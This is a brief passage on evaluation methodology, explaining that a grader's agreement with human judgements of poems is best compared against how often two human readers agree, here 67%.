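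Zhu recommends reporting how much the texts vary and giving each statistic alongside the value a perfect scorer would get. Poems have no correct verdicts, so the nearest substitute for that value is how well people agree on the same poems. In this example, two readers also agree on only 67% of the pairs, so the grader judges them about as accurately as one person does.
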